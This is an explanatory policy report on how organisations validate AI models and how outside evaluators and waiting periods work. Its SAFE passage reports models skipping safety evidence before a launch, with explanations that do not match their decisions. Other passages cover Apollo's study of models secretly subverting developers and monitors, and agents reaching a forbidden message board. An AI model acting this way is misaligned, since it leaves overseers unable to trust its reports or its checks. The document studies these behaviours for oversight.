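### When testing takes longer than a release cycle

Suppose the bank needs ten weeks to validate a version (test and approve it for its own use), and a new best model comes out every seven weeks. If the bank starts on the day a version comes out, a better one is already three weeks old when it finishes. The bank then spends another ten weeks validating the newest version. On this schedule, the version in use is between 10 and 27 weeks old, and one to three versions behind.

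Real releases are less regular. If seven weeks is the median gap between new leaders, at least half of all versions will lose the lead before a ten-week validation ends. If new leaders appear at random with that median gap, the share is 1 − 2^(−10/7), or about 63%.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) warns that a government agency's pilot programme may also be obsolete before it reaches full scale. The federal budget process begins a year and a half before the financial year, so agencies have to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

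Using an older version of a model isn't necessarily dangerous, because the newer one can be worse for a particular job. GPT-5.4, for example, misstated the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Using an older version is riskier when the newer one fixes a weakness that attackers already know about.

The bank could start validating each version on its release day, even if it hasn't finished validating the previous one. The version in use would then never be more than 17 weeks old, but the bank would sometimes need two teams. It could also run a few days of quick tests on every version and save the ten-week validation for those that offer a real improvement.

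The developer can take this choice away by retiring the old version. If it gives eight weeks' notice and the bank needs ten to validate a replacement, the bank will be two weeks short even if it starts that day. It must then use a version it hasn't finished testing, cut the tests short or suspend the service. A contract that guarantees at least ten weeks' notice would solve this, but wouldn't help with a sudden withdrawal like Fable 5's. To prepare for a sudden withdrawal, the bank needs a second model that it has already validated.

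### Rules for US federal agencies

US federal agencies have detailed public rules for using AI. The main ones are in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its testing rules.

The strictest requirements apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.

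An agency that can't see a model's code or data still has to test it. OMB, the White House budget office that issued the memorandum, allows the agency to send the model questions and study the answers, or to give the vendor test data and receive the results. The second method requires the agency to trust the vendor to run the test properly, and it lets the vendor see the test. OMB separately encourages agencies to check that vendors haven't trained their systems on the test data.

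After launch, agencies must watch for changes to the system and to how people use it. According to the memorandum, a change of purpose can make earlier evaluations misleading even if the software stays the same, so agencies must plan to reassess a system after any significant modification.

If a high-impact use doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop it. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

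### How well agencies complied

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper protections, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

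Other agencies reclassified some of their systems. According to FedScoop, the Department of Energy decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot products were no longer high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. That may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But agencies have an incentive to classify systems this way, because it lets them avoid the work of testing.

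In August, the government's personnel office took a similar view of several uses of AI in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the office thought AI that helps evaluate applicants was probably not high-impact. Such a tool can still influence who gets a job, even if an official makes the final choice.

The published records are incomplete. Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact uses that agencies had deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about managing risks. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts responses to each requirement in OMB's 2025 inventory. Agencies reported that arrangements for testing before deployment were complete for 45 of 445 high-impact uses and in progress for 82. They left the answer blank for the other 318.

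A blank entry doesn't prove that an agency did no testing, because some of the 445 systems weren't yet in use and the count may leave out updates from April 2026. Completed entries are also limited evidence, since agencies describe their own work.

Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither answered FedScoop nor published an update after the deadline. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that Homeland Security has also changed its internal AI policy to let its chief AI officer waive the department's own rules, including its bans on certain uses. The officer can't waive laws or government-wide policy this way, so M-25-21 still applies.

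A shortage of expertise may explain some of the gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 44 AI contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials who handled such purchases. Collins (2026) writes in *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* that officials had limited access to people who could assess how well AI systems performed. According to FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says*, four agencies also weren't prepared to share lessons from their purchases, such as which tests to require in a contract, because their policies didn't require them to collect any.

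All of this evidence concerns government agencies. Most private companies don't have to publish a comparable inventory, and the federal figures can't show how often those companies test models themselves.

### Duties in the European Union

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the EU AI Act requires deployers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to follow the provider's instructions and have competent people oversee the system. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

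Deployers must also act on warning signs, without waiting for proof of harm. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a deployer with reason to think that a system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This rule mostly helps with problems that appear during use, whereas M-25-21 requires agencies to look for them beforehand.

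These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a law dated 27 July 2026 postponed them. The EU AI Act's *Article 26* now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Until then, the Commission can't rely on deployers' reports under this article to alert it to a problem.

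### Cloud providers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude models through their cloud services. Like other deployers, they use models built by another company, but their security researchers can find weaknesses that most customers would miss. Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension.

A cloud provider's warning also carries more weight. Amazon's chief executive could call the Treasury Secretary, while a small company with the same finding would probably have had to use the developer's reporting channels. After the suspension, Anthropic set up a team to monitor those channels around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to rate such findings.

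The cloud companies have conflicts of interest. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and all three develop their own models. A shared rating would make it easier to check whether a provider had exaggerated a rival's flaw or played down one in a model it sells.

### When an AI model decides whether to look

A deployer could also let an AI agent decide on launches or updates. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether models in that position look at safety evidence when they don't have to.

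The test, called SAFE, puts a model in charge of launching a system in one of five fields, such as healthcare or cybersecurity. The model can launch immediately or inspect safety evidence first. Inspecting reveals a problem, and the model then chooses whether to halt the launch, go ahead or partly fix the problem. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns none.

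Tafveez varied the chance of finding a problem, its severity, the way the prompt presented the evidence, and the penalty for looking, which ranged from 0 to 60 points. In one further condition, asking for the evidence triggered a mandatory review that could cancel the project. This produced 900 scenarios, and Tafveez tested each of four models on every scenario five times.

The first results column below covers the scenarios that offered the model a named safety report. The other two columns come from a follow-up with 50 selected scenarios, where the evidence was scattered among background records.

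| Model | Inspected a named report | Inspected when looking was free | Inspected when looking cost 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 100% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 100% | 18% |

Skipping the evidence is sometimes reasonable. If every problem would make the launch fail, finding one saves 150 points. Under the earlier rule for slower tests, checking the evidence when doing so loses 60 points is then worthwhile only if the chance of a problem is above 40%.

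The models' decisions depended on cost and severity but depended little on probability. o3 inspected the report in 15% of cases when the likely problem was negligible and 89% when it was severe. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by only 13 to 21 percentage points for o3, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Under the same rule, that higher chance should have changed the decision at two of the four stated costs, 30 and 60 points.

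The models' explanations didn't reveal this. Almost all of them described weighing expected gains and losses. Tafveez also reran cases where Sonnet 4.6 had skipped the evidence, this time with the chance of a problem raised to 70%. Over 90% of the model's new explanations mentioned the increase, but it changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

Models that looked usually acted well on what they found. When the finding warranted a halt, they halted in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

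SAFE is much simpler than a real launch. The prompts told the models that evidence might exist and what it would cost, so the results don't show whether a model would identify missing evidence without being prompted. Tafveez chose some of the 50 follow-up scenarios because models had tended to skip the evidence in them, so the drop in the last column looks larger than it would in general. The most severe problem also involved bias against a protected group, so legal risk as well as severity may have affected the models' responses. The study covers only four models, not including GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

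The results still suggest some simple precautions. A deployer can include the safety report in the information it gives the agent, so the agent doesn't have to look for it, or use ordinary software to block a launch until the agent has opened the report. Making the check part of a formal procedure may also help. GPT-5.5 and both Claude models almost always inspected the evidence when asking for it triggered a mandatory review, even though the review could have cancelled the project.

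## Independent evaluators and waiting periods

Customers and officials who rely on a developer's published results have to trust the developer. Some of the most useful evidence also arrives weeks or months after a model is ready to use. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work with internal data, which could make results more credible. To help address the delay in evidence, Anthropic also set aside time between training a new model and using it to help build the next one.

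### What an embedded evaluator does

An *embedded evaluator* works for an outside organisation but has long-term access to a developer's systems and staff, much like an employee. In September 2026, Amodei called for every leading AI company to host such evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted them to report incidents, check whether companies follow their stated safety practices, and help assess both the training process and the finished products.

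Outside testing had usually been shorter and narrower. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside testing as evaluating models to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. An outside tester who has a model for two weeks can test its behavior, but can't see whether staff dismissed an alert during its training.

When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR still had to trust that the answers were complete.

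Longer access for evaluators might have helped before the Hugging Face break-in. The important evidence in May and June was in OpenAI's server logs and its on-call staff's decisions, which no test of a finished model would have revealed. An embedded evaluator could have found the agents' message board, but only by looking in the right place.

Evaluators also need freedom to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. An embedded evaluator would learn much more, but the public might not learn more if the evaluator needed the same approval to publish.

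### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

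Anthropic withholds the architecture from METR's evaluators because they may also work for other companies and could leak it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues on other projects with Anthropic can't see their work.

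Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may publicly judge whether the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. A company that removes an embarrassing passage therefore risks a public complaint, although readers still can't check who is right.

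METR has the highest of three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The conflict between secrecy and publication is hard to avoid, since details of how a company trains a model can be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of the model's risks.

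Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose its own examiner, and another is scale. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents.

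METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research. If a company ended the relationship, METR would lose these benefits.

### METR's finding on the speed of development

On 5 November, METR published the results of a separate investigation at Anthropic that began before the company committed to embedded evaluators. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

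METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

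METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they reported being around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

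Access to unreleased models strongly affected the conclusion about whether AI development had accelerated. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone with only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in speed. Outside testers who waited for each release would have learned about the acceleration later.

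The estimate could still be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern. Access gave METR a better answer, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement instead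 of checking its evidence.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the findings and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood under the policy. Amodei announced several new precautions on 30 November, 25 days after METR published its findings, but the news reports don't show that the findings prompted them.

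### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Their staff can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation gets only what OpenAI considers necessary for its task.

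Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, by testing four claims:

- Training didn't reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests and red-teaming don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal deployment and detection. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

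Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that staff had ignored three alarms, Apollo could look for the alarms in the logs. If it couldn't find them and OpenAI refused to confirm the account, Apollo could report the refusal but not the engineer's claim.

OpenAI and Apollo have to agree on which models, time periods and questions to cover, and OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

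The other three organisations have different tasks:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, it can decide what to investigate. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
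- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who can use them to make repairs, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would cover how evaluation results inform release decisions, which outsiders have seldom been able to study directly. The assessment could show, for example, whether the Safety Advisory Group saw a worrying result before a launch, or only a summary that left it out.

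### Why critics say OpenAI broke its promise

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may deter employees from reporting problems with management.

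According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. METR had asked to study internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example, but the first phase covers only one training run. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

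OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The agreements still fall well short of employee-like access, but they could produce useful findings because METR and Apollo will see training records that earlier testers rarely saw. A finding of no problems would apply only to the models and questions that OpenAI had agreed to include.

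### The White House Accord

OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page, voluntary document. Each company agreed to have four layers of control:

1. Technical and operational controls on its models during training and deployment, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems.
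2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
4. An independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The fourth layer could shorten the delay before evaluation results are used, because an evaluator who finds a problem could report it to the board without going through the managers responsible for it. The accord alone doesn't ensure this. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. A company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor.

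### What each depth of access can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ in how much auditors have to take on trust. The table applies the same idea to the autumn agreements. Its last column is an inference from the terms of each agreement, not a rating of theirs.

| Arrangement | Access | What a favourable result could establish |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report and supporting information | The argument is sound if the information is accurate and complete |
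| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests, their results and selected models, for six weeks | The tests are well made and cover important behaviour |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff, for four months | The agreed evidence contains no sign that models tried to subvert controls |
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what an internal risk team can see | Practice matches the company's claims in the areas METR had time to check |
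| Highest assurance level | Continuous, independently verified access | The company hasn't concealed anything important |

Evaluators would need to know that the records were complete to meet the highest level. Even an employee can't be sure of that, because a manager could keep a server out of the logs or hold a meeting without notes. Having METR inside Anthropic is a large improvement on brief testing, but it can't guarantee that the company is honest.

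### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Better access doesn't help evaluators get evidence that only emerges over time. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described three steps Anthropic was taking to slow down and one he wants Congress to require. These steps hold back different things for different reasons.

| Measure | What it holds back | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days | To stop a new model from starting immediately on the next generation |
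| Proposed legal waiting period | The same use, at all companies that the law covers | 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend | To keep automated development from accelerating out of control, and give people time to study the model |
| Pause in general release | Public release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse | To let safety and security measures keep up |
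| Training delay | The first stage of training for the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

The 14-day wait is experimental and applies only to models that advance the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Safety research is exempt, so staff can use a new model from the first day to look for flaws in it. But a model with an undiscovered flaw could then be writing the code for the company's safeguards. The line between safety research and other research is also unclear, because a tool that finds errors in a training run could make the next model both safer and more capable.

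Anthropic's waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. Global News sees the difference as a sign of the pressure to keep up with rivals. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its waiting period.

The pause in general release addresses misuse by customers, so it wouldn't stop Anthropic's own staff from using a model. The company separately postponed full internal deployment of one frontier model. Scripps News reports that Amodei said setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays".

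Anthropic is using the training delay partly to set up computing systems that better protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

### The case for a fixed wait

Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The case for making it law depends on five premises:

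1. AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors, so each improvement can speed up the next.
2. Some serious flaws in a new model become apparent only after weeks of study.
3. A flawed model that helps build its successor can do damage that is hard to undo.
4. Companies won't wait long enough unless a law makes them.
5. Outsiders can check a date more easily than a company's judgement that its model is safe.

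METR's November finding supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but METR also found that people still lead the work. Amodei says today's models can't build successors on their own. A waiting period introduced now would mostly prepare for a danger he thinks may come soon.

There is good evidence that some evaluation results take weeks, but much less that a flawed model would pass its flaws on or sabotage its successor. The closest case is the research model that OpenAI trained while agents could reach the forbidden message board. Its later behaviour suggests that an unnoticed problem during training can have lasting effects, but no earlier model had deliberately passed the problem on.

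Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence for the claim that companies won't wait. It adopted a waiting period though no law required one, but chose 14 days when its chief executive thought 60 to 90 days would be right.

To enforce a legally required waiting period, someone has to decide when training ended, whether the model advanced the frontier and which research counts as safety work. These judgments are harder to check than a date. A regulator without access to the company would have to accept the company's answers, so the waiting period would work much better with evaluators embedded there.

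Even if all five premises hold, a fixed waiting period may be shorter or longer than a test needs. Two weeks is enough for the Frontier Model Forum's usual assessment of a model near a threshold. Transluce's six-week assessment would fit within 60 days, and METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic within 90. Apollo's four months wouldn't fit within any of the periods. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks of sessions, and its results came out almost six months later. An agency could extend the wait for an unfinished test, but a company whose tests finished early would wait longer than necessary.

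A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a wait would slow development. Suppose progress depends entirely on the best model that researchers are allowed to use. Let k be the rate at which ability grows without a wait, and r the rate with a wait of w days. The best permitted model is then only e^(−rw) times as able as the newest one, so

r = k × e^(−rw)

If ability doubles every 120 days without a wait, it would double every 129 days with a 14-day wait, 157 with a 60-day wait and 172 with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because people and computing power also drive progress. On these assumptions, Anthropic's wait gives staff time to examine a model and hardly slows development. The legal wait would slow it noticeably.

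### Rivals, regulators and lost benefits

Rivals that don't wait could overtake companies that do. In the same simple model, a rival that starts six months behind and never waits would catch up in about 20 months with a company that waits 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, points out that Google had launched four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. A US law could bind Google as well as Anthropic, but not Chinese developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind.

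Amodei answers that the United States can slow Chinese developers in other ways, such as restricting chip exports, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This is plausible for a wait of two or three months, but less convincing if an agency keeps extending the wait or if chips get past the export controls.

The power to extend a wait also worries people who distrust regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. He says Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, and he expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour.

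The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is a reason to take this objection seriously, since officials shut down a product within hours and never published their evidence. But a fixed waiting period leaves officials less discretion than the export-control order did. Congress could limit that discretion further by capping the number of extensions and requiring the agency to give reasons that a court can review.

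Delay also postpones benefits. OpenAI argues that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and strengthening defences against hackers. Amodei agrees that the benefits are great, which is one of his reasons for opposing a complete pause. The legal wait would mainly delay the next model, because a chemist could still use a new model to look for drugs while its developer was barred from using it to build a successor. Anthropic's pause in general release delays benefits more directly, since most customers can't use the new models at all.

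### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI published an alternative proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. It would require sufficient safeguards before each of a series of thresholds based partly on perplexity. OpenAI also wants to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with the limits possibly rising as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

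OpenAI focused the first threshold on monitoring because more capable models have been harder to monitor. After GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI itself would find this threshold hard to meet.

OpenAI wants the standards to apply across the industry so that careful companies don't fall behind. It said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Earlier in the autumn, it had called on governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and said that a company that couldn't meet them without slowing down should put safety first.

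The advantage of OpenAI's rule over a fixed wait is that the delay depends on the evidence. Suppose a model finishes training on 1 March. Under a 60-day wait, the developer could use it to help build a successor from 30 April unless an agency intervened, even if an important test was unfinished. Under OpenAI's rule, the developer could train a model beyond the next threshold immediately if it had already demonstrated the safeguards. Otherwise it would have to wait until it had, which might take until autumn.

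The disadvantage is that someone has to decide what counts as sufficient. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require judgement, and a company eager to continue may judge its own safeguards generously. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

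The two approaches are compatible. WPXI reports that Amodei also wants to stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. A law could require a minimum wait, to allow time for evidence that takes longer to collect, and then require the developer to show that its safeguards are good enough. Embedded evaluators could check the evidence throughout.

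It would still be unclear who has the authority to block a deployment. Amodei wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to carry out mandatory tests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that tests and audits may have no "teeth", and asks who would decide whether a company's risk report was good enough. OpenAI left open how its limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.
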